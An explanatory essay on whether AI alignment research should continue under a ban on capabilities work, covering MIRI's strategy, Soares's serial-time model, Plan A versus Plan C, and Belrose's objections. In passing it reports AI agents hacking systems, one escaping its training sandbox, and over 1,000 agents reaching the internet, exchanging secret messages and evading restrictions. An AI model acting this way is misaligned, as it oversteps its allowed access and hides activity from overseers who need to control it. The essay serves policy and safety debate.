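# Alignment research under a ban on AI capabilities work, and whether pessimistic writing about the field deters recruits

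## Background: the proposed bans and the state of alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Many people who follow this work closely want to halt the development of more capable AI because they think nobody yet knows how to ensure the safety of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This position has led to two disputes. The first is whether alignment research should continue during a halt, and in what form. The second is about people in and around the field who write bluntly in public about how badly it is doing. Some of their colleagues think this drives away the gifted recruits the field needs.

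### The kinds of research

Training a chatbot to admit when it does not know an answer, even if a confident guess would please the user more, is alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, regardless of what people use them for, such as by training a larger model on more computer code so that it programs better. A single project can be both, since a model that does what its developers intend is usually a better product.

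Alignment researchers work in two styles. Empirical alignment research, also called prosaic alignment, relies on experiments with existing models. A team might give a model a programming task whose automatic test has a loophole, count how often the model exploits it, change the training, and count again. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on theory, mathematics and philosophy. A researcher might try to state, and then prove, the conditions under which a machine with goals of its own would let its operators switch it off. Much conceptual work belongs to agent foundations, the study of what it means for an idealised agent to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. A ban on new models would affect the two styles quite differently, because experimenters need models and often a lot of computing power, while theorists can make considerable progress without either.

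Field-building is recruiting, training and funding people to work in a research field, for example by paying recent graduates to spend a summer on a project with an experienced alignment researcher.

### Three kinds of ban

A capabilities ban is an enforced halt to building more capable AI. The proposals differ mainly in who would enforce it and what would end it.

The most sweeping proposal is a treaty with no end date. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. An international agreement with real powers would enforce it. MIRI took up the idea in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and has since drafted a treaty. It wants the halt to last until human understanding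 of these systems, and justified confidence in that understanding, has changed drastically, and until people can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. In a footnote to the update, MIRI says that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. If governments are unwilling to go that far now, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery to impose a moratorium later.

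A second route is an ordinary law against superintelligence, which a country could pass without waiting for a treaty. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. Such a law would target the end product, so in principle it could still allow today's models and modest improvements on them. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, targets a process instead. In *Statement*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Aguirre also wants licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and the exclusion of non-compliant companies from national markets.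 That exclusion would give one country's law some reach abroad, because foreign companies would have to comply in order to sell there.

Companies can also pause their work temporarily, and two did so in part in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended some of its training after its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked systems they should have left alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the sealed-off environment in which it was training.

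A pause by one company binds no other company, and it is not strictly a ban, because no one outside the company enforces it. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026) reported that in June the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. An agreement among companies could avoid this problem if they had a way to check on one another.

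### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

Talk of slowing AI development quickly became respectable in the second half of 2026, but it was not the same as support for a ban. In July the public learned that AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 28 July, Fortune (2026) reported, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement with more than 1,200 signatures from among them. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were "losing control" of the technology.

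Then, on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The fullest statement of what this meant came from Anthropic's chief executive. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access of the sort an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
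- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators are the firmest part of the September commitments. The rest depended on other companies and on governments, and the same report listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Donald Trump as obstacles. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough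 time to align and safeguard each model before moving on.

The United Nations General Assembly opened its debates the following week. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold. They did not ask for a halt. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump told the Assembly that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

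Altman, Amodei and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports Altman as saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, that is a demanding condition, and some advocates of a ban would say that nobody can meet it for superintelligence.

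By November, Amodei (2026) had outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

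OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to a ban in structure, though not in spirit. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin noted, they did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Still, if companies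 adopted the scheme and someone enforced it, development would stop at each threshold until alignment researchers produced the safety results needed to continue.

### From a small theoretical field to a divided one

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly set up communities of people who cared about risks to human survival, work that would now count as field-building. In 2013 it began to focus on agent foundations and on getting the young field outside MIRI off to a good start. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy set of projects. Nate Soares, then its head, wrote in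 2020 that this effort had "largely failed".

Experimental work meanwhile grew inside the AI companies. One reason is that experiments on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, need access that the companies have. The best-known technique from this side of the field is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016 and describes Anthropic's founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a company builds carefully, publishes its safety techniques and so gets its rivals to adopt them. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for experiment over pure theory, saying it does not assume that theoretical principles alone can predict every future alignment problem.

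This growth did little to reassure MIRI. In a strategy update published in January 2024 by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI judged that most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or in ways that assumed those difficulties away. It counted its own research among the efforts that had made little progress. Time also seemed short. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, was nine years away.

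After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon describes a US Senate forum that opened with the majority leader asking those present for their probability of doom. This unexpected response, together with its pessimism about research, led MIRI to make policy and public communication its first priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI now had less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope that governments would agree to stop frontier development "for a very long time". The following month, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as persuading the major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

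MIRI still did some alignment research after the turn, "though much less than before", according to a member of the communications team who commented later that year under a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the announcement's footnotes, one of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed with the turn, arguing that research was where MIRI had most to offer in the longer run. Soares and Yudkowsky dissented in the other direction. They held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, but should pursue human intelligence amplification, raising that ability by biological or technical means, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

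### Why the two questions belong together

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" He wrote that studying alignment on the models of that period was like doing human psychology with bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. MIRI has a far longer halt in mind, but would end it only after a change in what people know, which somebody would have to bring about. In either case, the extra time would do little good unless able people used it well.

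There may not be many such people. One reader who replied to MIRI's announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem. If that rough guess is even nearly right, gaining or losing a handful of recruits would matter a good deal. People who are choosing a career read what the field writes about itself. Some of this is self-critical writing, in which people in or near alignment say publicly that the field's work is failing, misdirected or harmful. Bourgon's announcement is an example. It opens with the judgement that the field is very unlikely to succeed in time, and it ends by inviting readers to watch MIRI's careers page. The reader who made the guess worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to try. MIRI's position was that candour about such things is a good default.

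How much that exchange matters depends on the first dispute. If alignment research can make real progress during a halt, gloomy writing undermines the purpose of the halt whenever it deters a gifted person. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, that person might do more good in neuroscience or genetics, and turning them away from alignment would do much less harm.

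## The case for continuing alignment research during a ban

A capabilities ban affects when, and perhaps whether, people build superintelligence, but not how dangerous it would be if they did. This is the main reason to continue alignment research during a ban. The argument also assumes that the ban might end and that research could make a difference before then.

A formula makes it easier to see where someone could disagree. Let p be the chance that a ban holds for ever. Let s be the chance that, if it fails, whoever builds superintelligence knows how to make it safe. The chance that somebody builds an unsafe one is then (1 − p) × (1 − s). Enforcement raises p, and alignment research raises s. With p at 50% and s at 10%, the danger is 45%. If research lifts s to 50%, the danger falls to 25% without any improvement in enforcement. These numbers are only for illustration. But anyone who thinks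 the research pointless during a ban has to believe either that p is very close to 100% or that researchers cannot raise s. (A critic might also say that alignment research lowers p by helping people build more capable AI, which is a dispute of its own.)

### How a ban could end

A treaty can collapse when a major power withdraws. A company or government can also violate it by training a forbidden model in secret. And governments can lift a ban because they believe the danger has passed or are tired of going without the benefits.

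AI risk researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters think. Grace was answering people who worry about overregulation, but the same point is a reason not to rely on a ban alone. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" from which it would be hard to restart, because AI now depends on heavy investment and investors are easily scared off. Even then, chips would keep improving and each later attempt would cost less, so this sounds more like a long delay than an end to AI development.

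Most of the proposed bans are meant to end once AI has become safe. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025 and which had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The full statement is a single sentence, included in the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only once there is a "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

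Not all the signatories expect the condition for lifting the ban to be met. The actor Stephen Fry said there was no need for superintelligence at all, because by definition people could neither understand nor control it. If he is right, the prohibition is effectively permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio wrote that science must work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people, which somebody would have to research. Scientists cannot reach a consensus on the safety of something that none of them is studying, so if alignment research stopped when the ban began, the ban would either last for ever or end for some worse reason than safety.

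### Soares's model of serial time

How much a ban achieves also depends on how much of the remaining work can be sped up by adding people. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI described a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each. Extra people cannot shorten these, because each step depends on the one before. Soares calls the calendar time that such work needs "serial time". The four pieces can be done in parallel with one another, so the fastest solution takes 25 years and needs 184 people at first, 180 on the parallel work and four on the serial work.

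Soares's example of parallel work is studying the behaviour of an artificial mind, since many researchers can make separate observations at the same time. His example of more serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compared this to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody had to go away for years and rethink the basics. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts, which only a new generation, trained in the old methods but young enough to see past them, manages to replace. If alignment needs three rounds of such replacement, even 25 years would be quick.

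The table applies these numbers to bans of different lengths. It assumes that nobody has started yet, that enough able people are available, and that dangerous AI arrives on the day the ban ends.

| Length of ban | Person-years completed if research continues | Serial years still needed if research continues | Serial years still needed if research stops | People needed to finish the parallel work during the ban |
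|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 920 of 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 180 |
| 10 years | 940 of 1,000 | 15 | 25 | 90 |
| 25 years | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 | 25 | 36 |

If research continues during a five-year ban, the field ends the ban with 92% of the labour done but no solution, because each of the four serial pieces is only a fifth complete. A ten-year ban brings the total to 94%, which is hardly better. Only the 25-year ban is long enough, with no time to spare. If research stops during the ban, the ban's length makes no difference.

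In practice, dangerous AI would arrive some time after a ban ended. Suppose it is three years away when the ban begins, and companies later resume exactly where they left off. Researchers who work throughout a ban of 5, 10 or 25 years would then have 8, 13 or 28 years in total, and the shortest adequate ban would last 22 years. Researchers who stop for the ban would have three years, however long it lasted.

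Doubling the number of able researchers from 184 to 368 would not shorten the work, because the parallel pieces would still take five years each and the serial ones 25. More people would help if the field has too few to begin with, as Soares suspects. In his more realistic version, only a tenth of the researchers do the job correctly, and only half the time, so it takes 20 people to get the output of one. The parallel work then needs 3,600 people over five years, 1,800 over ten, or 720 over 25, so a longer ban can make up for a small field on that work. The serial work needs somebody capable on each of its four pieces from the start, and recruits working elsewhere can't make up for a piece that has nobody.

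Soares calls this a toy model, with the 25 years and the four pieces invented, and says his real view is more complicated. He was also addressing a different question, whether people should do capabilities research because it also helps alignment a little. He replied that if AGI is 26 years off, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even in exchange for all 900 parallel person-years. By the same reasoning, a ban is valuable, and stopping alignment research during it would be a waste. Soares wrote at the time that most futures that go well do so mainly because of major progress on alignment over the coming years and decades. He has since come to think that people with amplified intelligence should do that work, but somebody would still have to do it before the ban ended.

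The most outdated assumption is that people do all the thinking. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, observes that AI meant chatbots in 2024 and is proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If AI can get through decades' worth of mathematical thought that quickly, work that would take a human researcher 25 serial years may take far fewer calendar years. A five-year ban would be just long enough if AI tools that already existed when it began made the serial work five times faster and people were allowed to use them. Alignment may not speed up as much as mathematics has, though, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a definition of "safe" is the right one.

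### What a halt needs besides the halt

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the same dependence in more general terms. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. He distinguishes three "security factors":

- Safety progress is people's ability to build the next level of AI safely.
- Risk evaluation is their ability to tell how dangerous a given development is, now and in the near future.
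- Capability restraint is their ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

A ban is only capability restraint. It gives researchers time to make safety progress, and at the end a government must use risk evaluation to decide whether they have made enough. Carlsmith expects AI to take over much of the alignment work, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, but he points out that AIs doing this research would also need time. He criticizes people who reject restraint outright. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, he says, then "our plan is to die" in those cases.

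Carlsmith also describes the main practical difficulty with continuing research under an international ban. A simple halt, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier to design than an agreement that also allows alignment research and includes a way to approve further steps, which he calls "green-lighting". An international body that judges whether a new model is safe may need to see algorithms and other secrets that countries do not want to share. The arrangement would also tend to concentrate AI development, and therefore power, in a few hands, which is one of his chief worries.

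That is a serious objection, because exceptions make any rule harder to police. Under a total halt, an inspector who finds a large cluster of AI chips training a model has found a violation. If the treaty exempts alignment research, the inspector has to work out what the training is for. Theoretical work does not raise this problem. Carlsmith considers halting first and settling the rest once the situation is more secure, but he warns that if the halt is not fully effective for a long period, the questions about research and approval could become urgent quickly. He thinks an international ban should probably leave room for both.

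### Plan A and Plan C

A global halt may never happen, and in October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander set off a long argument about how much to prepare for that possibility. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the strategies described by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause on AI development, ideally one lasting decades. During the pause, people would research alignment or human intelligence amplification, or else strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

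Plan C applies if nobody can get a global pause in time and the race continues. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, which might be six months or only two. They "burn the lead" on alignment research and then, just before their rivals catch up, release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander wants them to wait until the last moment because they could then do the research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. He admits that the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

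The time available differs greatly between the two. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) had earlier given durations for a similar set of plans. Plan A allows about ten years for safety work, during which AI advances slowly and under control. Plan B allows one to three years, and Plan C gives a leading company two to nine months. To fit Soares's 25 serial years into ten, research would have to go two and a half times as fast as he assumed. It would have to go 33 times as fast to fit into nine months, and 150 times as fast to fit into two. So if some of this research does need serial time, Plan C can work only if AI can do conceptual research extremely fast or people have done most of it beforehand.

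This is a practical reason to continue alignment research during a ban, and it does not depend on Soares's exact numbers. If a global pause collapses after eight years, the companies that fall back on Plan C start from whatever alignment researchers know by then. If research continued during the pause, they can use eight years of additional work, but if it stopped, they have a few months to build on old results.

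Alexander argues against a narrower position, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA. He thinks too many people now want this without a plan for what happens if the race goes on. As he describes it, SURA requires any company or country that takes the danger seriously to stop, whatever its rivals do, and requires employees to resign even if they work on alignment. He objects that this would wreck Plan C, which needs safety-minded companies to be in the lead and to have the best alignment teams they can get, while raising the chance of Plan A little or not at all.

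Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that the two plans conflict less than this suggests. He agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably will not happen and that many of the ways humanity survives involve Plan C. But he expects reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out to help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also takes seriously the view that alignment under Plan C is close to hopeless.

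Vitalik objects to Plan C because safety-minded companies must get a lead before they can use it up, so the plan requires them to race for now. He says this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for getting to powerful AI first, since in both cases people who are sure they are the good guys speed up to beat the bad guys. Alexander replied, in a passage that Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one. Vitalik's objection does not apply to research during a ban, because nobody needs to race to gain time for it.

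### Pausing without losing the researchers

Alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that stopping does not have to mean dismissing people. Much of the quarrel over SURA comes from the assumption that it does. In what he calls the good version of a unilateral pause, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, which might mean only its training runs for frontier models or its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff who were building more capable models to alignment and product work. The company defines the pause to fit its own teams and existing work, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt that definition with other companies and countries over time. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

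Irving's proposal removes much of the conflict that Alexander describes, because a company that pauses in this way keeps its alignment team and adds to it. In Soares's terms, the transferred staff would help with the parallel work but do little for the serial work, especially if the pause lasts only months. It is uncertain how many of them would be any good at alignment, and some would be improving products instead.

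The two also disagree about how a pause could spread. Irving denies that it is always easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others pause too, even though no company would then take the risk alone. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. His own plan has part of the same problem, because the company still has to judge whether the others have followed before it resumes. But its development stays paused while it decides, and a rival's new model is much clearer evidence than a rival's promise.

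Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends something similar for a whole country in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious, while governments try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then it should proceed as slowly as possible without losing the race.

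Milder measures give researchers very little extra time. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but both delays are far shorter than any estimate of how long conceptual research takes.

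Before a ban, alignment research and campaigns for a halt compete for the same donors. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, exchanged and revised statements on which deserved more, and their positions were much closer by the end. A ban would ease the competition because campaigners would have achieved their aim. Governments would probably pay for most of the enforcement and diplomacy still needed.

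### Would a permanent ban be enough?

The opposing view is that if governments permanently enforced a ban on superintelligence, there would be nothing to align. In the formula above, p would equal 100% and s would not matter. Some who hold this view add that people would lose little. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and would rather have controllable tools.

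The logic is sound, but enforcement would have to work every year. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing within 50 years and 63% within 100.

The yearly risk would probably grow, too. Carlsmith explains that governments can track computing power fairly well, because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and the chips come through a very specific supply chain, but that better methods are much harder to monitor or prevent. As methods improve, any chips that inspectors miss become steadily more dangerous. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a secret project would need about a thousandth of what it would need today. If chips also doubled in performance every two years, it would need about one 33,000th as many chips. These rates are illustrative, and a strict ban could slow both by restricting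 chip manufacture and AI research. But to stop progress in methods altogether, governments would have to police what people think about and write down.

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Belrose counts such a tyranny as an existential risk in itself. The argument applies to any global pause, including one with a thriving research programme, but it is strongest against a permanent ban, under which those institutions could never be dismantled. If alignment research succeeds, governments could end the ban and give up their enforcement powers.

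Few of the people who most want a halt defend a permanent one. MIRI does not, and Lifland wants to prevent AI that threatens human survival, but only until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Both positions require alignment research, or something very like it, to succeed eventually.

### How much of the problem is solved

Nobody has measured how far alignment research has come, and the public estimates are informed guesses. Lifland and his colleagues think Amodei's extra year or two would not be enough. They don't believe we are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI. Their considered judgement, which isn't based on a calculation, is that it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

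One writer in the field did attempt a calculation in early 2026, and arrived at 10% to 20%. The starting point was a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to impossible. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) The writer asked AI models for rough estimates of the work that each had taken:

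- Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900.
- Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took around 3.5 million.
- P versus NP had so far absorbed 3,000 to 6,000 without a solution.
- Alignment and AI safety had absorbed somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 since 2001, with a middle figure of about 10,000.

The writer then compared the fields at equal effort. Rocketry had reached 10,000 person-years by about 1950, by which time American engineers had been test-firing captured German V-2s. Steam safety reached that level in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. The writer thought alignment was further along than rocketry had been, but less far along than steam safety. The 10% to 20% figure came from a survey of progress on the problems in Yudkowsky's well-known 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. The writer concluded that the field was very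 unlikely to finish in time, and proposed more than doubling its growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

The percentage is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The estimates of past effort came from chatbots, and two estimates of the same quantity did not overlap. The writer calls the final figure a "guesstimate". If 10,000 person-years is 10% to 20% of the job, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, but only if every person-year makes equal progress toward the solution.

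Soares's model shows how badly that assumption could fail. With his more realistic staffing, the parallel work takes 18,000 person-years of actual employment. By the estimates above, the field has already put in between 20% and 150% of that. Either most of the effort has gone to the wrong things, or the numbers in the toy model are far too low, or the field has done much of the parallel work and barely started the serial part. According to the 2026 estimate, alignment is unlikely to depend on one missing insight and will probably resemble nuclear or aviation safety, in which engineers add precautions until the risk is low enough. In that case, the percentage is a meaningful measure of progress. But if researchers still lack an essential concept, they could have done 90% of the labour and be nowhere near a solution.

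The writer says the estimate rests overwhelmingly on progress from roughly the past five years. Most of that progress came from work on large language models, while companies were constantly releasing more capable ones. Under a ban, researchers would have to work without a steady supply of more capable models.

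## Whether alignment research can progress without new models

In 2023 Nora Belrose argued that holding back new models would badly damage alignment research. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. *AI pause will likely backfire* applies this to AI. Researchers need to watch a model misbehave, choose a correction and check that it worked, and a pause breaks this loop by leaving them nothing newer to test. At the time they would have had only GPT-4 or weaker models, and Belrose thought people could already align GPT-4 pretty well. (She did not count jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into saying something harmful, because even a well-meaning human assistant can fall for a trick.)

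### The field before GPT-3

Belrose argues mainly from history. She says the field has already been through something like a pause, because alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study until OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on the forum LessWrong, and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks they had very little to show for it, and cites MIRI's own admission that its research failed. She considers Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", which he began in 2016, mostly irrelevant to modern AI. In these games, a machine has to work out what a person wants while helping to achieve it. Some ideas from those years may have done harm, such as the belief that an advanced AI would rigidly maximize a single measure of value. Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas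 become orthodoxy because no experiment can show that they are wrong.

A long pause could also make the next model harder to align. Belrose wants each new AI to be only modestly more capable than the last, so that people can use well-tested older systems to help align it. But if a ban doesn't cover chip research, chips will keep improving. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, the first new model could be far more capable than anything researchers had studied, and their work on old models might not apply to it.

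The historical argument is weaker than it looks. After 2020 the field gained money and people as well as better models, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress came from the models. MIRI's failure also does not show that the newer work is succeeding. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, most approaches will fail with or without good models to study.

Some critics say methods like RLHF only teach a model to play a nicer character, without giving it the goals people want it to have. In the comments on her essay, Belrose answered that internalizing a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalize from their training. Her answer is reasonable, but it weakens her case against a pause, since researchers can study generalization in the models they already have.

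### Money and people

A ban could also leave alignment research short of money and talent. AI companies employ many experimental alignment researchers and pay for their computing power out of sales and investment. If a pause scares off investors, as the forum writer wolajacy expects, the alignment budget could shrink. Companies also align their models partly because customers want products that follow instructions, and a company with no new product coming has less reason to do this work. Ambitious graduates might prefer a field that is still advancing.

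Much depends on what the ban allows and what would end it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team. The treaty lets companies keep running and selling existing models, so they would retain some revenue while saving the cost of ever larger training runs. One suggested condition for lifting its restrictions is a strong alignment research field that has been solving problems for years. Any company or government that wanted superintelligence would then have a good reason to pay for alignment research, because it would be the only legal way to get there.

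Governments could also hire the researchers. In 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work to make them less tempted to help other countries build weapons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for supporting AI experts who lose their jobs because of the treaty. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers. Paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion, which the United States and China could easily afford. But the draft articles don't set up such a programme.

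A ban in only some countries would be worse for recruitment. Belrose predicts that researchers would move to countries without one or work remotely for laboratories there. But she expects the least safety-conscious researchers to go first, so alignment might lose fewer people than capabilities research.

### What researchers could do with the models of 2026

Conceptual alignment research needs no new models. If Soares is right that the hardest steps need decades of serial time, it may also gain the most from a ban. But Belrose's history is most damaging here, because conceptual research is what the field was doing before 2020. Theorists today do have a big advantage over their predecessors, because they can check ideas about minds against AI systems that reason, plan and sometimes deceive.

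Researchers could also keep experimenting on existing models. Belrose, arguing for optimism about alignment in general, gives a good reason to think this would be productive. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number inside one, which nobody can do with a brain. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that reading the numbers isn't the same as understanding them, and that nobody can say with any certainty why an AI made a particular choice. If both are right, researchers could have years of work to do on a single frozen model.

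The claim that little remained to fix is not defensible for the models of 2026, though it may have been for GPT-4. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the public learned in July that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Researchers do not need a more capable model to investigate why the agents did this, or to test whether different training would have prevented it.

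So a ban starting now would not return the field to 2019, or even to 2023. One part of Belrose's argument still holds, which is that some failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist. Her opponents agree. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, when humanity might be unable to recover from a mistake. Belrose concludes that people should approach those levels in small steps and learn on the way, while MIRI concludes that they should stay away until they understand much more. Research on existing models cannot settle the disagreement, because neither side can observe these failures in them.

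### Frozen models as research assistants

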